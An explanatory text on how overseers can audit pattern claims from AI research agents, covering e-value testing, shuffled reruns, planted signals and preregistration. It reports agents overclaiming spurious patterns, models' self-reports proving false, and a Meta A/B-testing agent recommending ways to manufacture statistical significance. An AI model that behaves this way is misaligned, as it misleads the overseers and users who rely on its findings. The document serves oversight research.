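In most cases so far, an agent searched for patterns and an overseer had to judge its claims. Overseers also search for patterns themselves when they examine how AI models behave. For example, a developer might ask an agent to find out when an image generator shows only right-handed people. The agent may see a few striking pictures and report a tendency that does not exist.

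In the Google DeepMind study *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues tested five ways of using language models for such searches without statistical tests. In one, self-report, the agent asked the model about its own behaviour. In another, an "investigator" agent kept a research log and used it to choose its next questions. On two text tasks, the average share of false findings ranged from 27% for the investigator to 93% for self-report. On three image tasks, it ranged from 51% to 67%.

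The DISCO method works in rounds. In each round, an agent proposes a pattern, such as "the model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat", or returns to an earlier one. Before any prompts are written, the agent fixes the statistical test, the direction of the effect and the baseline for comparison, which stay the same in later rounds. In a separate call, a language model that has seen none of the results writes a batch of new prompts. The agent sends them to the target model, has the responses classified, and calculates a p-value. DISCO converts this to an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds for the same pattern.

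DISCO stops testing a pattern after three rounds, or earlier if the product reaches 50 or falls below 0.99. Once it has used all its prompts, it applies eBH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, to decide which patterns to accept. eBH sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(kα), and accepts the patterns with the k largest e-values. The procedure is valid even if the patterns are closely related.

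Suppose DISCO tests ten patterns with a target of 10%, and the four largest e-values are 60, 55, 40 and 26. Their limits are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25. The fourth value is above its limit, so the procedure accepts all four.

Ordinary eBH requires the researcher to set K, or an upper bound on it, in advance. With 400 prompts in batches of 20, the agent could test up to 20 patterns. Using K = 20 would double the limits to 200, 100, 66.7 and 50, and the procedure would accept none of the four patterns. DISCO instead uses the number of patterns it actually tested.

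That creates a new risk, because an agent that sees the results could stop proposing patterns just when a false one looks strong by chance. K would then be smallest when the misleading evidence was strongest. To prevent this, the agent that proposes patterns sees only the earlier proposals, how many rounds each has had, and whether the evidence falls into a low, middle or high range. It never sees the target model's responses. Madras and colleagues also adjust the final threshold to allow for the little information these ranges reveal. In their experiments, they expected the resulting guarantee to hold with about 97% probability on average.

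No list of a model's true behaviours exists, so they retested every reported pattern on 100 new prompts. They counted a finding as confirmed if its new p-value was 0.05 or less. They estimated the false discovery rate separately, mainly from the number of new p-values above 0.5. Half of false findings should have p-values in that range, so doubling the number estimates how many findings were false. The table gives averages per search.

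| Method | Text: confirmed findings | Text: false discovery rate | Images: confirmed findings | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent, then eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Search in rounds, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| Search in rounds, accept any pattern whose product reaches 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |
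| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |

DISCO confirmed about 60–70% more findings than the version with a fixed K. But accepting any pattern whose product reached 10, with no correction for the number of patterns, worked about as well, probably because the proposing agent guessed well enough on these tasks that most of the patterns it pursued were real. In a simulation where real behaviours were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded its target for false discoveries and DISCO did not. An overseer rarely knows beforehand whether most of the patterns an agent pursues will be real.

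Among the confirmed patterns, the image generator drew gentle cats in orange more often than aggressive ones, and it showed right-handed people more often in sports than in everyday tasks such as writing. When models had to complete the mirror image of a pattern, DISCO found that one model failed on delicate snowflakes much more than 10% of the time. Self-report produced a claim that another model struggled with dense or fragmented patterns, but that model succeeded on 99 of the 100 new trials.

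DISCO did less well on the mirror task as a whole, averaging about one confirmed finding per search. The investigator agent averaged 2.25, with a false discovery rate of 41%. An overseer who can easily recheck every finding might reasonably prefer the investigator's longer list.

These methods suit the study of model behaviour unusually well, because an overseer can always generate new prompts. But new prompts from the same generator may have the same quirks as the old ones, and Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may not hold for prompts written differently. As with the Upworthy headlines, the language model that classifies the responses can also make the same mistake in the search and the recheck. The mirror task avoids that problem because a program scores the images by comparing their pixels.

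## How an overseer can audit a claimed discovery

Suppose a research agent has two million trial court opinions, each labeled with its date, judge, length and whether a higher court later reversed it. Asked to find what sets the reversed decisions apart, the agent reports that judges who quote a dictionary are reversed more often. Higher courts reversed 7.40% of the 100,000 opinions that quote one and 7.03% of the rest (p = 0.00001). The agent's trace log lists 4,000 analysis paths.

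A Bonferroni correction gives 0.00001 × 4,000 = 0.04, which is below 0.05. About a thousand more paths would raise it to 0.05, and the log may leave out more than that. Before logging began, the agent may have plotted reversal rates against dozens of features, dropped courts with patchy records and decided what counts as a dictionary. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes correct their own p-values for multiple tests. These corrections do not make the results reliable, because the set of tests an agent corrects for also depends on the data.

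### Rerunning the whole search

The overseer can avoid counting paths by running the agent on data that contain no pattern. They shuffle the reversals among the opinions, so that any link between wording and outcome is accidental, and give the agent the shuffled copy with the same prompt, tools and time limit. They do this 99 times. Suppose that 12 runs end with a claim at least as strong as the original, meaning a reported p-value of 0.00001 or less. The search-wide p-value is then

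(12 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.13

This kind of search produces an equally impressive result about one time in eight, even when there is no real pattern to find. If the search had covered only the 4,000 logged paths, at most about 4% of the shuffled copies should have produced such a result. The unlogged choices seem to have roughly tripled the risk of a false discovery.

The extra 1 in the top and bottom of the fraction stands for the original run, which is equivalent to one more shuffle if the opinions contain no real pattern. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many programs leave it out, which makes p-values too small and sometimes zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no shuffle duplicates another or the original. With 99 copies, the lowest possible value is 0.01. The estimate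 is also rough, since 12 matches in 99 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%.

The agent has to repeat the entire search on each shuffled copy. If the overseer shuffled the reversals but retested only the dictionary pattern, about one copy in 100,000 would match it, which just reproduces the original p-value. In Gelman and Loken's notation, such a test keeps φ(y), the choice the agent made after seeing the real data. On a shuffled copy y′, the agent might have noticed Latin phrases or opinions issued in August instead, so a full rerun computes T(y′; φ(y′)). The permutation test in the Genesis experiment also lacked a full rerun, because it reassigned the dates a million times but never repeated the choice of names.

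Even a full rerun repeats only the choices made inside the run. If a user rewrote the prompt after three disappointing results, or ran ten agents and forwarded the best report, the overseer has to repeat those steps too.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. It answered 100 times on the real data and 100 times on copies with every column shuffled, using a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). In both sets of runs, they made small changes that should not matter, such as adding irrelevant columns or hinting at an answer. On five datasets, the agent leaned towards yes on the real data and answered quite differently on the shuffled copies. On another five, it leaned towards no.

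For the last dataset, looking only at the real runs would have been misleading. Their answers averaged 55.8, significantly above the midpoint, but the distribution of those answers overlapped by 28% with that of the answers to pure noise, above the researchers' limit of 20%. The agent's stated confidence did not reliably indicate how stable its answers were.

An agent can run such controls itself, but someone else should judge the claim by the results. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let agents choose a question, write down their plans and carry out the study. In one study, the controls with no real effect showed changes as large as those in the real data, yet the abstract did not follow the rule the agent had written beforehand.

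Gunsilius and colleagues also use their reruns on random parts of a dataset to correct the p-value of a single reported analysis. Let A be the event that the agent chooses that analysis again, and F the event that its p-value is at least as low as the one reported. If there is no effect, F has probability p, and by Bayes' rule

Pr(F | A) = p × Pr(A | F)/Pr(A) = λp

The multiplier λ is how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks good, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. If those rates are 60% and 30%, λ is 2, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, λ was nearly 2 for GPT-6.1-Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis, so it needed no correction. The method assumes that the prompt did not depend on the data and that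 the agent describes its analysis accurately.

### What the shuffle has to preserve

A shuffled copy should differ from the real corpus only in the link under test. Suppose that long opinions are both more likely to quote a dictionary and more likely to be wrong:

| | Number | Quote a dictionary | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long opinions | 1,000,000 | 6% | 8.8% |
| Short opinions | 1,000,000 | 4% | 5.3% |

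Suppose also that quoting a dictionary makes no difference to the reversal rate among either long or short opinions. Long opinions make up 60% of the opinions that quote a dictionary and 49.5% of the others. This difference in length alone produces reversal rates of 7.40% and 7.03%, which accounts for the entire reported difference.

If the overseer shuffles the reversals across all two million opinions, both rates will be close to 7.05% in every shuffled copy. The real gap will stand out, and the overseer will attribute it to dictionaries when it comes from length. If they shuffle reversals only among opinions of similar length, the copies will show the gap too, and the real one will not stand out.

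The overseer should also account for dates, because dictionary quotations may have become popular just as higher courts became stricter. Judges matter too, since one who often quotes dictionaries and often gets reversed may have written hundreds of the opinions. The overseer should therefore shuffle the reversal outcomes only among opinions by the same judge, from about the same year and of similar length.

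In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) searched weather records from 46 winters for conditions that predict changes in the circulation of air over the Arctic. Their 772 starting dates were far from independent, because days in the same winter resemble one another. They repeated the complete search on 100 shuffled versions of the records ("null universes"), moving each winter as a whole to preserve its internal structure.

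Finer groups leave less to shuffle, so if a judge wrote only one long opinion in 1974, there is nothing to swap it with. The shuffle also preserves only the features the overseer thinks of. If opinions in tax cases are more likely both to use dictionaries and to be reversed, the shuffle has to preserve the subject of the case as well. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column separately, which also broke the links among the explanatory variables. A dataset could therefore pass their checks because of a confounding factor like length.

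A language model's memory can also produce a misleading pass. The model may have read articles about reversals, or know how famous cases ended, and this knowledge helps only on the real corpus. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that its models had probably seen most of the papers they reanalysed, and that nobody could tell whether they were recalling or analysing.

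An overseer can check for recall by withholding the evidence. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give fresh agents the same starting information as the original agent, including any web pages it read, but none of its later measurements. If a fresh agent matches the original's score, the experiments were not necessary for the result. In two tests on real data, none of 96 fresh agents matched it. With 99% confidence, this puts the chance of a match below 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%. But if the true chance were 1%, 96 attempts would still produce no match 38% of the time. For the court corpus, the overseer could withhold the reversals and see whether any agent still guesses the dictionary pattern.

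### Testing the reported pattern

Suppose only one shuffled copy had matched the claim, giving a search-wide p-value of 0.02. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the overseer would still want to test the pattern itself.

The most direct test is to freeze the agent's code, word list and statistical test, and run them once on opinions published since the search. If the new sample is too small, the test can easily miss a real effect. A p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to a z-statistic of 4.4, and the expected z-statistic is proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 100,000 new opinions, a twentieth of the original number, it is only 4.4/√20 = 1.0, even if the effect is as large as reported. The test would then reach significance about 17% of the time, so a failure would be only weak evidence against the discovery. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 800,000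 opinions, and probably more, because the strongest result of a search tends to exaggerate the effect.

Testing a pattern on new data can reveal that it arose by chance, but not that a confounding factor caused it. For example, if court opinions that cite dictionaries are reversed more often only because they tend to be longer, the same pattern will appear in new opinions.

A new word list can reveal that the agent tuned its own list to fit the results. The agent may have counted *Black's Law Dictionary* but not medical dictionaries, or counted "the ordinary meaning of the word" as a quotation. The overseer can ask a lawyer who has not seen the results to write a list, as the critics of the Genesis codes asked Emanuel for new names. Anyone who labels opinions should not know which ones higher courts reversed. If the pattern disappears with the lawyer's list, the agent's definition probably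 produced it, although a careless list can also hide a real effect. If the pattern survives, it may still be an accident of which cases reached a higher court, because the new list leaves the reversals unchanged.

The overseer can also change one choice at a time, as in the study of variations, such as by restoring the dropped courts or starting in 1960 instead of 1950. A result that depends on a single cut-off deserves suspicion. But such changes weaken most striking results a little, and a confounded result may survive them all. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* used agents to try many combinations of choices for each paper. On average, about 24% of the analyses supported the paper's result. The figure was 23% among analyses that used only options an auditing agent had rated valid. Poor alternatives therefore do not explain the low figure, but only one agent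 rated the options, and a result that most analyses do not support can still be right.

### Planting true patterns

The checks so far look for false claims, but an overseer can also test how often the agent misses real patterns by planting some in copies of the data. For example, they might choose a harmless phrase that appears in 100,000 opinions and change the outcome of 400 of these from upheld to reversed. This raises the phrase's reversal rate by 0.4 percentage points, about the size of the dictionary effect. They then run the agent to see whether it reports the phrase. If it finds 12 of 20 such patterns, each planted in a separate copy, it misses about 40%, though with so few trials the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

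Rewolinski and colleagues similarly built artificial outcomes in which the real variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. The agent's answers generally moved closer to yes as the signal grew. Such tests measure sensitivity only to the kinds of pattern that the testers thought to plant.

Physicists have tested an entire research organisation by planting fake signals. LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, searches for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2010, when LIGO was collecting data with the Virgo detector in Italy, nobody had detected one directly. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals. A sealed envelope would record whether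 they had.

On 16 September 2010, gravitational-wave detectors picked up a signal that looked like a merger. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how analysts estimated how often noise would produce such a signal. They shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's and repeated the analysis. This shuffle preserves the noise at each site but destroys genuine coincidences. With a hundred shifts, they could establish only that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 23 years.

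The analysts then tried every possible five-second shift over four months of data, which amounted to 200,000 years of background. They found five coincidences at least as strong as the signal, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because the search had covered six combinations of mass range and detectors, they multiplied the rate by six, which gives about one in 7,000 years. All five coincidences paired the signal's own trace at one detector with noise at the other. A strong real pattern can leak into shuffled data in this way and make the estimated false-alarm rate too high.

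The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked it, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted. The analysis had detected it but gave the wrong merger type and sky position, because the software that created the fake signal had two bugs.

One loud signal can show only that a search is able to succeed. LIGO relies on many simulated signals that are not secret to estimate how often a search succeeds. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, also calls the exercise "an extreme one" in the effort and time it took.

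Whoever plants a pattern has to keep a record of it. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalysed LIGO's old data with modern software and found an apparent merger of two neutron stars from June 2007. Noise would produce a signal that significant about once in a billion years. They traced it to a fake signal that someone had fed into the Louisiana detector but that was missing from the public list of such signals. An overseer who forgets to remove a planted phrase from the court corpus could mislead the next researcher in the same way.

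### Plans, attempts at refutation and audited sessions

An overseer's own choices can also bias an audit. An overseer who chooses how to shuffle the data after seeing the results may be able to get whichever verdict they prefer. Before the first rerun, they should therefore fix the number of shuffled copies, the features to preserve in them, and the definition of an equally strong claim.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, presented in 2026, offers a template for preregistration plans. It covers experiments in which AI agents are the participants, but much of it would also suit agents that analyse data. Under it, researchers fix the model, prompts and other settings in advance, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. If later steps depend on early results, they also write down beforehand the rule for choosing those steps.

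A simulation in the paper varied these choices across 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as confirmation of the result. The template therefore requires researchers who plan several versions to list them all and report every result.

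Researchers report their own pilot tests, so their disclosure is more credible when an overseer can confirm it with a trace log or with the company that runs the model.

In April 2026 Fa and Culjak argued that agents should spend their effort trying to refute their own findings. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time away from writing the next paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can just as easily produce the most relevant objections, so leaving them out is harder to excuse. Fa and Culjak want journals to require code that reviewers can run and to encourage reviewers to examine it with an agent.

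In a demonstration of the danger, two agents analyzed the same American health survey with opposite goals. One found that people with more vitamin D in their blood had slightly fewer symptoms of depression, by 0.045 points per 10 units (p = 0.0006). The other found no association (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they appear to, because the second analysis was less precise. Its 95% interval, converted to the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045.

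An agent told to refute a claim can do the same by discarding data until nothing is significant. An overseer should therefore ask whether an attempted refutation could have detected the effect if it were real. For the dictionary claim, a good attempt would compare opinions of equal length by the same judge, without throwing away most of the corpus.

Meta already audits an agent that helps its staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some sessions the agent recommended ways to manufacture statistical significance, such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some users asked for this, including one who wrote, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" A 30-day experiment has 24 such periods. Testing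 even four that do not overlap would give at least one false positive 19% of the time.

The company now checks completed sessions for searches across measures or dates, exclusions added after the results were known, and experiments extended after someone looked at the results. People may still search freely when debugging, but decisions to launch a product should rest on the measures, criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began. The language model chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code calculates every figure in a formal report, so the agent cannot invent a p-value there.

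Daley and colleagues do not say how many bad requests the audit catches. The audit also covers only what happens in the sessions, so if a user downloads the results and tries 24 periods in a spreadsheet, it has no record of those attempts.

### Objections

Strict rules can reject real discoveries. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier round of LIGO's blind tests, in which the planted merger fell in a period that a quality rule excluded because of ground vibrations in Louisiana. The analysts wrote that if the signal had not been planted, they would probably have pursued it anyway and ruled out the vibrations as its cause. An overseer can measure this loss by sending planted patterns through the whole audit, including the shuffled reruns and the fresh data, and counting how many the rules reject.

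AI auditors can be too strict as well. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of agents on real scientific data, deducts points both for rejecting sound data and for leaving known limitations out of the conclusions. Agents got perfect scores on 60.8% of the data-quality tasks but only 34.2% of the tasks on checking an analysis. The overseer can keep a claim that fails an audit as a lead for later testing. For example, the overseer can label the dictionary pattern as exploratory and test it when more opinions arrive.

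Some searches cost much more to rerun than others. At the $1.68 per 100 models that Miao and colleagues paid, running 4,000 paths costs about $67, and rerunning them 99 times costs about $6,650. That is a small price for a finding that might change how courts work, but too much to spend on every idea an agent has. A search in which a language model reads all two million opinions would cost far more, although the agent can reuse the model's labels when a shuffle changes only the reversals.

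With a threshold of 0.05, the overseer can also stop at the fifth match among the shuffled copies, because the final p-value can no longer be lower than 6/100. If 12% of copies match, this takes about 40 runs on average. It also makes sense to check for an obvious confounder, such as length, before starting any reruns.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that a plan is still needed when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, although some people say it has little value then. Expense used to limit the search, the paper argues, and something else now has to. Researchers in medicine routinely register reviews of published studies, which are also easy to redo in many ways.

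For a closed corpus, such as Genesis or the opinions of an abolished court, there may be no fresh data. An overseer can still rerun the analysis on shuffled data, replay it on parts of the data and try new word lists. Together these checks can rule out many explanations based on chance or tuning, but they can't show that the pattern extends beyond the surviving texts. Sometimes the claim has other consequences that the agent never examined. For instance, if citing a dictionary is a sign of a weak argument, higher courts should criticise the definition when they reverse the decision, and an overseer could check their written reasons for this. Where no such test exists, Fa and Culjak advise treating the result as a hypothesis.

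AI auditors may also share the errors of the agents they check. Two auditors that each miss 20% of flaws will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same flaws. Fujimura used a model from a different company as the reviewer. The reviewer recomputed the results of every first draft and found problems of interpretation, which the research agent then fixed. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

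More auditing does not always resolve the problems it finds. In the finance study, separate agents checked each step and found errors that needed fixing in the work on 49 papers. After the last round, 108 serious audit findings remained unresolved, 14 of which could change an estimate.

People can correct some of these mistakes if the records are easy to search. In one session that Queen and colleagues studied, an auditing agent claimed to have found a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after a scientist pointed to a figure in the paper. They also ran a separate test with altered claims, in which only three of six AI auditors noticed that a percentage in a report on another agent's work had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%. The summary they consulted lacked the true value and only pointed to another file.

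Checking the shuffled reruns takes less judgement. Ordinary code can recalculate the p-value in each of the 100 reports and count how many are at least as low as the original, whether or not an AI auditor finds the dictionary story convincing.
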